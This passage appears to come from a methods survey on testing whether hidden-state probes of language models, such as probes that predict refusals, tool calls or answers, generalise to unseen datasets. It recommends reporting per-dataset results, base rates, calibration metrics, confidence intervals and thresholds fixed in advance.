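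The link between hidden states and the label should be more stable across datasets when the choice comes at the start of the response, because, as Kazei argues for refusals, the model's late layers must encode it. The model uses the same weights to get from the top-layer state to the first token on every dataset, so the same properties of that state make a tool call likely whether the request is about weather or meetings. This argument covers only immediate choices. If a chain of thought comes first, the early hidden state may relate to the final choice differently on easy and hard questions.

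When a probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on, the model's choice is easier to predict than the correct answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes for the option that the model would pick were more accurate than probes for the correct option, often above 90%. But the paper used a separate probe for each benchmark, so its result doesn't show that the advantage holds when a probe is applied to a different dataset.

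There is little direct evidence on whether probes for a model's choices transfer to new datasets. Ashok and May's probes for a model's answers lost little accuracy on unseen datasets, and Boppana and colleagues' probe became overconfident for one of two models when the questions got harder. The most likely pattern is that probes for immediate choices will keep more of their ability to rank cases on new data than probes for correctness do, but their probabilities will become miscalibrated just as easily.

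### What a sound test reports

One unseen dataset isn't enough to test a probe, because the probe may fail on it or pass by luck, as the BBH result shows. Of the probe papers surveyed by Stacey and colleagues, 54% tested only one kind of change, and no two used the same combination of new datasets. Stacey and colleagues recommend using datasets from earlier work and testing a probe both after training it on a mixture that leaves one dataset out and after training it on a different task.

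Researchers should report results for each dataset separately and, where possible, for comparisons within a single problem. When Campos and colleagues predicted whether programs in a new programming language would pass their tests, the ROC-AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Most of the apparent skill came from recognising hard problems. For predictions of a model's choice, the equivalent is to compare requests on the same topic.

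Test reports should also give the base rate of every training and test set. Readers can then calculate the Brier score of a constant forecast and check whether ECE rose by more than the change in base rate would produce. Zhang and colleagues list the base rates of their training sets, but readers have to infer those of the test sets.

Results on new data should include ROC-AUC, ECE and the Brier score, before and after the base-rate correction. Zhang and colleagues give Brier scores only for the datasets their probes were trained on, so the paper doesn't show whether the KnowLogic probe, which ranked well but was poorly calibrated, beat a constant forecast on AIME. For a system that acts on rare requests, the share of those requests it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate is also worth reporting, because the typos lowered that share but hardly changed ROC-AUC.

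Each score needs a confidence interval that accounts for how the data were generated. Campos and colleagues compute theirs by repeatedly resampling whole problems, each with all the programs written for it. Training the probe with several different seeds captures another source of variation, which grows as the new data become less like the training data.

Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the new data. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation prompts, none of them long, then applied it unchanged. Tuning the threshold on the long prompts might have hidden much of the averaging probe's failure.
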